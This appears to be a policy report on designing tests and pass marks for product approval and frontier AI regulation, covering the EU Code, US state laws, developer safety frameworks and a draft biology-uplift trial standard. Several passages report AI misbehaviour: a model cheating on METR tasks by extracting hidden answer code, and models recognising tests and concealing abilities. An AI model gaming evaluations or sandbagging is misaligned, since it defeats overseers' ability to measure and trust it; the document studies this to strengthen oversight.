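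For medical devices, the FDA recognises standards from outside bodies on matters such as electrical safety. A company can declare that its device conforms to one of these standards instead of submitting full test data on that point. This works for hazards that many devices share, such as electric shock. But meeting the electrical standard doesn't show that a heart monitor measures a heartbeat correctly. Manufacturers also sit on many of the committees that write the standards, so they have some influence over how demanding the tests are.

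A regulator can also combine a fixed core test with extra modules for unusual features. Suppose the core is the standard test from the start of this section and costs 20, and one product in ten has a feature that needs an extra module costing 30. An applicant has a 30.5% chance of passing the core test. If approval is worth 100, the applicant will pay 20 for the core test but not 50 for the core test and the module, so requiring the module of everyone would stop all applications. If the regulator requires it only for products with the feature, the other nine in ten still apply.

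Applicants then have a reason to claim that their product is ordinary. The regulator should tie each module to something it can check, such as whether a car has a charging socket.

### When each approach works better

A standard test is most useful when many similar products need testing. If validating the standard test costs $500,000 and each tailored test would cost $50,000 more to design and review, the standard test pays for itself after ten products. If the products change after the fifth and the standard test no longer suits them, it recovers only half of its validation cost.

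A test that takes four years to develop is a poor match for products that makers replace every year. The regulator can reduce this problem by standardising the outcome instead of the details of the method. Fuel burned per kilometre is still meaningful when engines change, but a formula for how often drivers charge their cars can quickly become outdated.

The choice also depends on whether the product can behave differently when it is being tested. A chemical can't, so the OECD can safely publish its test procedures in full. A fixed public test is risky for software and some AI models, which can change their behavior during a test. A tailored test isn't automatically safer, since the applicant knows its details even better.

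A regulator with little expertise has good reason to prefer a standard test. Its staff may be able to check whether a laboratory followed a procedure, but not whether a company's own test design has a hidden flaw. Small countries can also share the work of writing the standard, as OECD members do, but they still need someone who can tell when it doesn't suit a new product.

### Secret, varied and random test items

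A regulator can make a standard test harder to game by keeping part of it secret. Suppose a product has to meet 100 requirements, and the regulator can check only 20. If it announces which 20, a company can ignore the other 80. If it draws them at random after the company has finished the product, it has a 49% chance of catching a product that breaks 3 requirements, and a 90% chance of catching one that breaks 10.

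Keeping a test's contents secret can reduce compliance when complying is expensive. Suppose a regulator checks 20 of 100 requirements and charges a company a penalty of 10 for each violation it finds. If the company doesn't know which 20 will be checked, each violation costs it 2 on average. It will therefore meet all 100 requirements if each costs 1 to meet, but none if each costs 3. If it knew which 20 would be checked, it would meet those 20 even at a cost of 3 each. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies this reasoning to schools and concludes that they should announce exactly what the test covers when pupils find learning hard. Secrecy is more likely to work in product approval, where a company can lose its whole market by failing a single requirement.

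Drawing items at random also makes the outcome depend partly on luck. The next table shows how often two products would pass with a 90% pass mark if the regulator drew the items from a very large pool.

| Items drawn | Product that meets 95% of the pool | Product that meets 80% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.6% |

Unlucky failures discourage testing in the same way that broken agreements do. Drawing more items reduces the role of luck but costs more. The regulator can also publish the subjects covered, the scoring rule and some sample items, so that only the selection of items is a surprise.

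Secret test items become less useful as more applicants see them. If the pool has 1,000 items and each applicant sees 20, ten applicants who share what they saw will know about 18% of the pool, and fifty will know about 64%. The regulator has to keep replacing items and checking that the new ones are as difficult as the old. Outsiders can't look for mistakes in items they haven't seen, so the regulator should publish items when it retires them.

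Surprise checks after approval are another option, but a regulator with few inspectors may achieve little by spreading the checks evenly. Suppose makers cheat unless at least half of their models face a road check, and the regulator can check only a quarter of all models. If it treats every maker alike, they all cheat. If it picks half of the makers at random, tells them they have been picked and checks half of their models, those makers comply, while the rest go on cheating at least until the next draw. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that such crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

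## Finding out what current AI rules require of developers' tests

Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the developer of an advanced AI model designs most of the model's tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether to release the model. The European Union and several American states regulate these choices, mainly by requiring developers to write down their methods and publish some of them. Unlike a drug company, which needs FDA approval before it can sell a drug, an AI developer can release its model first, and a government may object afterwards.

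### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has such risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also show compliance in other ways.

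Under the Code's safety chapter, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer writes a framework that sets out its own risk levels, its criteria for accepting a risk and the safeguards it would add at each level. Before release, the developer identifies and analyses the model's risks and judges them by these criteria. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

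The developer therefore chooses its own cutoff, though it must justify the choice. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is much weaker than agreeing a protocol in advance, because two weeks before release the developer has probably seen most of its results and can choose criteria it knows the model meets. However, it must log every change to the framework and explain why, so the AI Office can check whether the developer changed a criterion after a bad result.

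Repeated assessment can also let a hazardous model through by luck. Suppose such a model has a 10% chance of looking acceptable in each round, and the added safeguards do nothing. Over three independent rounds, it has a 27% chance of looking acceptable at least once. Real safeguards usually help, but as with drug trials, the AI Office needs to know about earlier failures to interpret a later pass.

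The Code sets stricter requirements for elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must use methods that are at least state-of-the-art and that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. This rules out a test that asks a model one plain question and records a refusal as inability.

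But "state of the art" can cover very different tests. Some evaluations count a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each task, and the attempts are independent, it would solve about 67% of the tasks under this rule. If the developer's cutoff is 50%, the model would exceed it with five attempts per task but not with one. A regulator that wants comparable results has to set the number of attempts or ask for results at several different numbers.

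The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with access that includes the model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception avoids pointless testing of near-copies, but gives developers a reason to describe a new model as a small update.

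Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and order recalls. Whether it can use these powers well depends on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to 5 to 15 developers and recommended a safety unit of 100 people. They warned that hundreds of models may exceed the computing threshold within a few years. A unit of that size could assign ten people to each of ten developers, but if it had to examine 300 models, each person would be responsible for three.

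### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects employees who report dangers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until January 2027 (WXXI News, October 2026). Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

The numbers in these laws determine who has to comply. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's law covers a model only if the computing also cost more than $100 million.

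Developers set their own safety criteria. In Illinois, a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must update it every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the law largely tracks those of California and New York.

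Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits start in January 2028 and that the law includes rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

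The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. Suppose a framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 35% with basic prompting and 60% with better tools and a larger computing budget. If the framework doesn't specify the tools or the budget, the developer can report 35% and truthfully say it followed the framework. An auditor could call the reliance on basic prompting a material gap, but only if it had the expertise to suspect the problem and enough access to rerun the test.

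In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI models from January. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary. As with the voluntary tests discussed earlier, a developer that expects a bad result can decline. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

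### Voluntary federal testing

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

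In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An outside auditor may find problems that a company's own staff missed, but because the accord is voluntary, a company can stop complying when an audit threatens a profitable release.

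### The developers' own cutoffs

OpenAI sets its cutoffs in its Preparedness Framework, which has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that its model Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The definition describes an ability in words, so people at OpenAI still have to decide which test results show that a model has it.

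OpenAI sometimes applies the safeguards for a level before it is sure that a model has reached that level. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026.

This practice partly reverses the burden of proof, since the developer avoids the safeguards only if its tests rule out the capability. Suppose that 30% of models are hazardous and that releasing a hazardous one without safeguards causes a loss of 20. Safeguards cost 1 and prevent 90% of the loss, so they are worth using if the chance of a hazard is above 5.6%. In the earlier example of trials for harm, a clean result from a test with 20% power lowered that chance only to 26%, so the developer should still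 apply the safeguards. A clean result at 90% power lowered it to 4%, so the developer could leave them off.

The rule gives a developer a reason to run better tests, and after a false alarm the developer only has to add safeguards, not give up the product. But safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A developer also has to show that its safeguards work, which requires another test with its own cutoff.

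The people who apply the cutoffs mostly work for the developer or sit on its board. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

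These arrangements have sometimes led a company to hold back a product. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The delay is better evidence than a written policy because it was costly, but it doesn't show how many models with similar problems OpenAI released.

### Rules that their author can change

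Anthropic sets its cutoffs in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Early such policies set conditions under which a company would halt development if its safeguards weren't good enough, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

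The case for this change is that if competitors keep going, a company that pauses may lose its lead without making the world much safer. That is a reasonable argument against relying on unilateral pledges. But a company most needs a pledge when it has a lot to lose by pausing, which is usually when a competitor is close behind. With an exception for that situation, the rule applies mainly when the company could pause without losing much.

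Anthropic has changed other parts of the policy too. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders need to see the old and new versions and the test results to tell whether an update corrects a badly drawn threshold or relaxes a good one. Anthropic keeps a record of changes to its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which preserves the earlier wording and target dates.

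A company that is free to weaken its own rules can also choose to do more than they require. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay benefits the public, but other developers and regulators can't rely on Anthropic to delay again.

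Disclosure laws may also discourage strict frameworks. If the law holds a developer to its published framework, each extra promise creates a new way to break the law. A developer can respond by publishing a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under SB 53 and the European Code. In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

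Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its main policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the framework as weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding rules on internal use of models. An auditor who checks only the framework may therefore miss a broken promise in the main policy. A law could avoid this by setting the framework's minimum content.

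### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. For example, a developer might argue that its model can't break into protected networks, and support this with test results and evidence that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

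In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this idea before a model is finished. Developers would have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star", though it acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

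Bu, in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The team behind the training run writes the safety case. It covers how the training discourages bad behaviour, how well the model is contained and how staff monitor it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
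3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each can veto the run.
4. During training, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

Individual vetoes make the review stricter than a majority vote. If three leaders each have a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run and judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one vetoes it. If each also wrongly vetoes 5% of safe runs, the company stops 14% of safe runs. The real protection is probably smaller, because leaders who read the same documents and work for the same company may all miss the same flaw. The dissent report reduces this risk only if its author can see the raw evidence and criticise colleagues without harming their own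 career.

The proposal also covers models that behave differently when tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track whether a model recognises it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking it. The guidelines cover only training, not a model's use inside the company or by customers. By mid-November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

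A safety case can combine evidence that no single test provides, and it requires the developer to state its assumptions. It still needs a cutoff, because someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company's own leaders would decide. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument but would have no veto.

### Proposals to let governments refuse a model

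Several U.S. proposals would give that decision to the government. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

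| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| American AI Security Act | The government, through a review before release | The developer hasn't carried out the NSA's recommendations |
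| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require the government to find or prove a danger before it acts, so a weak test that finds nothing would protect the developer. Anthropic's draft gives figures for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so a judge would still have to decide whether a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage is enough. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so other dangers wouldn't count, however large.

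The American AI Security Act comes closest to drug approval, but it would let a developer release its model if the government missed a 30-day deadline, which could be extended by another 30 days. If the NSA could review two models a month and ten arrived together, it would finish four by the extended deadline, and developers could release the other six without a completed review. A deadline prevents the endless requests for evidence in Henry and Ottaviani's model, but it also means that an understaffed regulator approves by default.

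None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was revising it to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a separate bill in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Amodei now supports mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and giving regulators the power to block both releases and training.

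### Would an FDA for AI work?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that AI regulators should learn from the FDA. It favoured approval at set points in a model's development, with developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe.

Carpenter, the FDA historian mentioned earlier, and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as licensing that depends on a minimum amount of testing, and give several reasons it might fit AI badly. The product is hard to define, many parties contribute to it, its harms may spread beyond its users, and some risks are too poorly understood to be given a probability. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could make approval more workable.

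Defining the product is a serious problem because a developer can give a model new tools, retrain it or let it work for longer after approval, while a drug stays the same. The American AI Security Act would require another review after a substantial modification, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial, and if the developer decides, it will be tempted to call them small.

The argument that requiring approval is premature is strongest where no test can distinguish a hazardous model from a harmless one. Any cutoff is then arbitrary, and a licence may give the public false confidence. But waiting for perfect tests would also be a mistake. The FDA gained its powers over several decades, and a developer that must pass a test before selling a model has a strong reason to help improve that test.

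Others object to giving regulators any power to refuse. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful models will become too cheap to control by licensing, and that licences would concentrate the market in a few companies. During the drafting of the European Code, a submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected to measures that it said would reverse the burden of proof, and warned of heavy administrative costs and less innovation.

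The cost of testing falls hardest on small companies. Required tests costing $20 million would take 4% of a year's revenue from a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.04% from one earning $50 billion. The regulator could exempt developers below a revenue threshold, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties. That would protect competition, but a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially as computing gets cheaper. A threshold based on what the model can do would be safer, though the regulator would need some test of the smaller models to apply it.

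Delay also gives competitors time to catch up. According to Mathur, Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the American lead over China at six to 12 months. A 60-day review of every American model would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. If developers can work on their next model during the review, each model arrives two months later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't add up across releases.

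## Writing a minimum testing standard for an AI model

Under current laws, developers mostly decide what their own tests have to show. A regulator could instead write a detailed standard for one claim at a time. A good candidate is the claim that a model doesn't materially help novices with hazardous biology, because researchers have already tested it in a large randomised trial.

In the draft below, if a model passes testing, the developer may release it without special biology safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If the model fails, or the developer doesn't test it, the safeguards have to stay on.

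| Part of the standard | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Novices don't succeed much more often with the model and the internet than with the internet alone |
| Margin | The trial rules out a rise of 6.6 percentage points in the success rate |
| Power | At least 175 people in each group, for an 80% chance that a harmless model passes |
| Elicitation | No refusals, trained participants, and the best set-up the developer uses in its products or published scores |
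| Positive control | A third group, with help already shown to work, does measurably better than the internet group |
| Scoring rule | One main outcome, scored by people who don't know who used the model |
| Protocol agreement | The regulator agrees the plan before anyone enrols |
| Cutoff | A one-sided 5% significance level, or a stricter one if a missed hazard would be very costly |
| New test | After a set rise in ability, a major new tool, or six months |

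### What the 2025 trial found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have either internet access only or internet access plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that model the steps of making a virus.

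The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an effect that large, which means it would have missed one almost two-thirds of the time.

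The trial was too small because its planners expected far more successes. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters who were surveyed also overestimated the rates, predicting 12% and 27%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimate that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubles the likelihood of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for approving a model.

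### The margin and the size of the trial

The calculation from the earlier rule-out trials also works for success rates. If p is the success rate without AI and the model has no effect, the trial needs

people per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.64 + 0.84)² ÷ margin²

The 1.64 comes from the one-sided 5% level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With p and the margin both at 6.6%, the formula gives about 175 people per group. With the 76 or 77 per group in the 2025 trial, a model that made no difference would have had only a 50% chance of passing.

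This formula treats the 6.6% rate as known. If the trial has to rule out a doubling of the rate measured in its own internet group, it needs about twice as many people.

| Success rate without AI | People per group to rule out a fixed rise of that size | People per group to rule out a doubling of the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 606 | 1,261 |
| 6.6% | 175 | 364 |
| 20% | 50 | 103 |

The choice between the two margins can decide the outcome. The 2025 result rules out a rise of more than about 5.4 percentage points at the one-sided 5% level, so it would meet the draft's margin. When the rise is measured as a ratio, the result narrowly fails to rule out a doubling at the same level. The two measures differ because the base rate is based on five people, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If it is 3%, a rise of 5 points would nearly triple it.

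The draft uses percentage points because the number of extra people who could succeed matters more than the ratio, and because the trial can be half the size. The minimum of 175 people per group guards against a pass based on a handful of successes. A regulator that wants to rule out a doubling of the success rate, whatever the base rate, should use the ratio and require about 364 people per group.

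A developer could also run a smaller study by proposing easier tasks, since a task with a 20% success rate needs only 50 people per group. But easier tasks may leave out the steps that stop most novices.

These sizes assume that the model doesn't help at all. If the model makes success 1.42 times as likely, it has a 37% chance of passing with 175 people per group, and the developer would need about 620 per group for an 80% chance. A developer that expects a small effect may prefer to keep the safeguards.

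### Minimum elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on the set-up, meaning the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that changing two settings tripled the scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. One setting kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised a long history instead of deleting the oldest part.

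The benchmark's organisers later tested GPT-6 Astra under two set-ups, as described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model and games | Basic set-up | Set-up with the developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores are its best from each set-up, at different levels of reasoning effort. The gap is almost the same at the highest effort, where the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize uses the basic set-up to compare models on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

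People easily mix up scores from different set-ups. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the basic set-up. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

A developer wants a set-up that gives aigh score when it tests a model's abilities but a low score when it tests for hazards. The draft therefore requires the hazard test to match the best set-up the developer uses elsewhere. This is more specific than the European Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement and easier to check.

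Elicitation also depends on the participants. In the 2025 trial, the researchers switched off the models' safety filters and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more use alone might not have changed the result much. A regulator could require participants to pass a short test of their AI skills before researchers assign them to groups.

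Poor elicitation makes a harmful model more likely to pass. A model that would double the success rate has a 5% chance of passing the draft test. If the participants get only half the help it could give, that chance rises to 30%.

### A positive control

A trial in which almost everyone fails may be unable to show that any help works. The draft therefore adds a third group, which gets help that earlier studies found effective, such as sessions with an experienced technician. If this help raises the success rate from 6.6% to 15%, a trial with 175 people per group has an 81% chance of detecting the increase.

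Tests without human participants need a positive control too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and reporting how often the test elicits that ability. The regulator also needs to know how often the test flags an acceptable model.

Testers can have a high success rate at getting harmful answers even when their test is not very informative. Suppose they get a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 9. If they instead get a harmful answer from 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5.

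### The scoring rule

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on how the scorer treats the attempts in which it cheated.

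| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. If a rule required safeguards for models above 40 hours, the model would be exempt only under the first method, which is METR's usual one. A developer allowed to choose the method after the test would therefore have a reason to pick that one. For a hazard test, the regulator could require a pass both with and without the disputed attempts. It should also specify the wording of the tasks, because METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats.

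Scoring can be wrong even when nobody cheats. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial. In one task, the original scoring suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main barrier.

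But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 had used suitable materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41%, not 21%. The new scoring leaves the trial's main result unchanged, but wrong advice from the AI explains more of the failures than it first seemed to. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

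### The protocol agreement and the cutoff

The 2025 trial also shows why a protocol agreement has to specify which participants the main analysis includes. In one task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, with a p-value of 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, with a p-value of 0.025. A developer that could choose after seeing the results would report the full group because the difference was smaller, while a critic would prefer the regular attenders. Hong and colleagues had chosen the full group for their main analysis in advance.

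They did change two other parts of the plan. They lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach it, and they switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. Both changes were reasonable, and they made them before learning who was in which group. The draft would allow such changes only under the same condition and with the regulator's consent, as with FDA's special protocol assessment.

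The right cutoff again depends on the prior and the harm from each error. A harmless model has an 80% chance of passing the draft test, 16 times the 5% chance for a model that doubles the success rate. If 30% of models are hazardous, a pass lowers the chance that a model is hazardous to 2.6%. Safeguards in the earlier example were worth using only when that chance was above 5.6%, so the developer could leave them off.

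If the loss from a missed hazard is 100 instead of 20, the safeguards are worth using when the probability of the hazard is above 1.1%, and the same pass is no longer enough. The significance level would have to fall to about 2.1%, which requires 234 people per group. Kaur likewise uses the prior odds and the relative losses from the two errors to derive how much evidence a clean result must supply.

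A strict significance level protects the public only if the developer has the burden of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. Suppose a regulator adopted this level but approved any model whose trial found no significant effect. With 175 people per group, a model that doubled the success rate would then have about a 70% chance of approval, compared with 34% at the 5% level.

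### Models that change during and after the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during its trial. Participants in the 2025 trial got access to two new models in the later weeks, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, which makes the result clearer but doesn't stop it from going out of date. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February.

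In its lessons from the trial, METR (2026) proposes running such trials about every six months. Developers would use quicker benchmarks for each new release, and the trials would check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. If a regulator needs constant evidence, METR suggests a continuous trial that recruits people as new models appear.

This is the most practical remedy, but one trial isn't enough to interpret a benchmark. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet AI made no significant difference to the trial's main outcome. The regulator needs trials of weaker and stronger models to learn how high a model must score before it helps novices. The benchmark also has to be difficult enough to distinguish between new models.

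A developer shouldn't have to repeat the trial after every small update. METR carried over its earlier conclusions when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it saw no risk-critical changes in what the model could do with its tools, how it was built or what its training rewarded. A regulator could check for the same three kinds of change, comparing each release with the last model that went through a trial. If it compared each release only with the one before, ten updates could each add 2 points to a benchmark score, 20 in total, without triggering a new trial.

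A model can also become more useful after release without further training. OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, and outside companies may take months to build good tools around a new model. The regulator could allow for this by halving the margin to 3.3 points, but the trial would then need 700 people per group. It is cheaper to require a new test when a better set-up appears. METR also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months.

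Retesting works only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) can't recall the copies. A model whose weights will be published should therefore pass before release, with any safeguards that users could remove turned off.

### Models that recognise the test

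A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. This possibility also weakens a positive control because, as Kaur points out, a test may bring out an ability in a reference model that has no reason to hide it and still miss the same ability in the model under test.

Concealment has the same effect as poor elicitation, so a model that held back half of its help would again have a 30% chance of passing. A trial with novices may be harder for the model to recognise as a test than a fixed list of dangerous questions, because the conversations look more like ordinary use. The regulator could also give testers a copy of the model trained to hide a harmless ability and see whether they notice.

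Reading the model's reasoning helps too. OpenAI gave METR access to it, along with a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also avoids training on this reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

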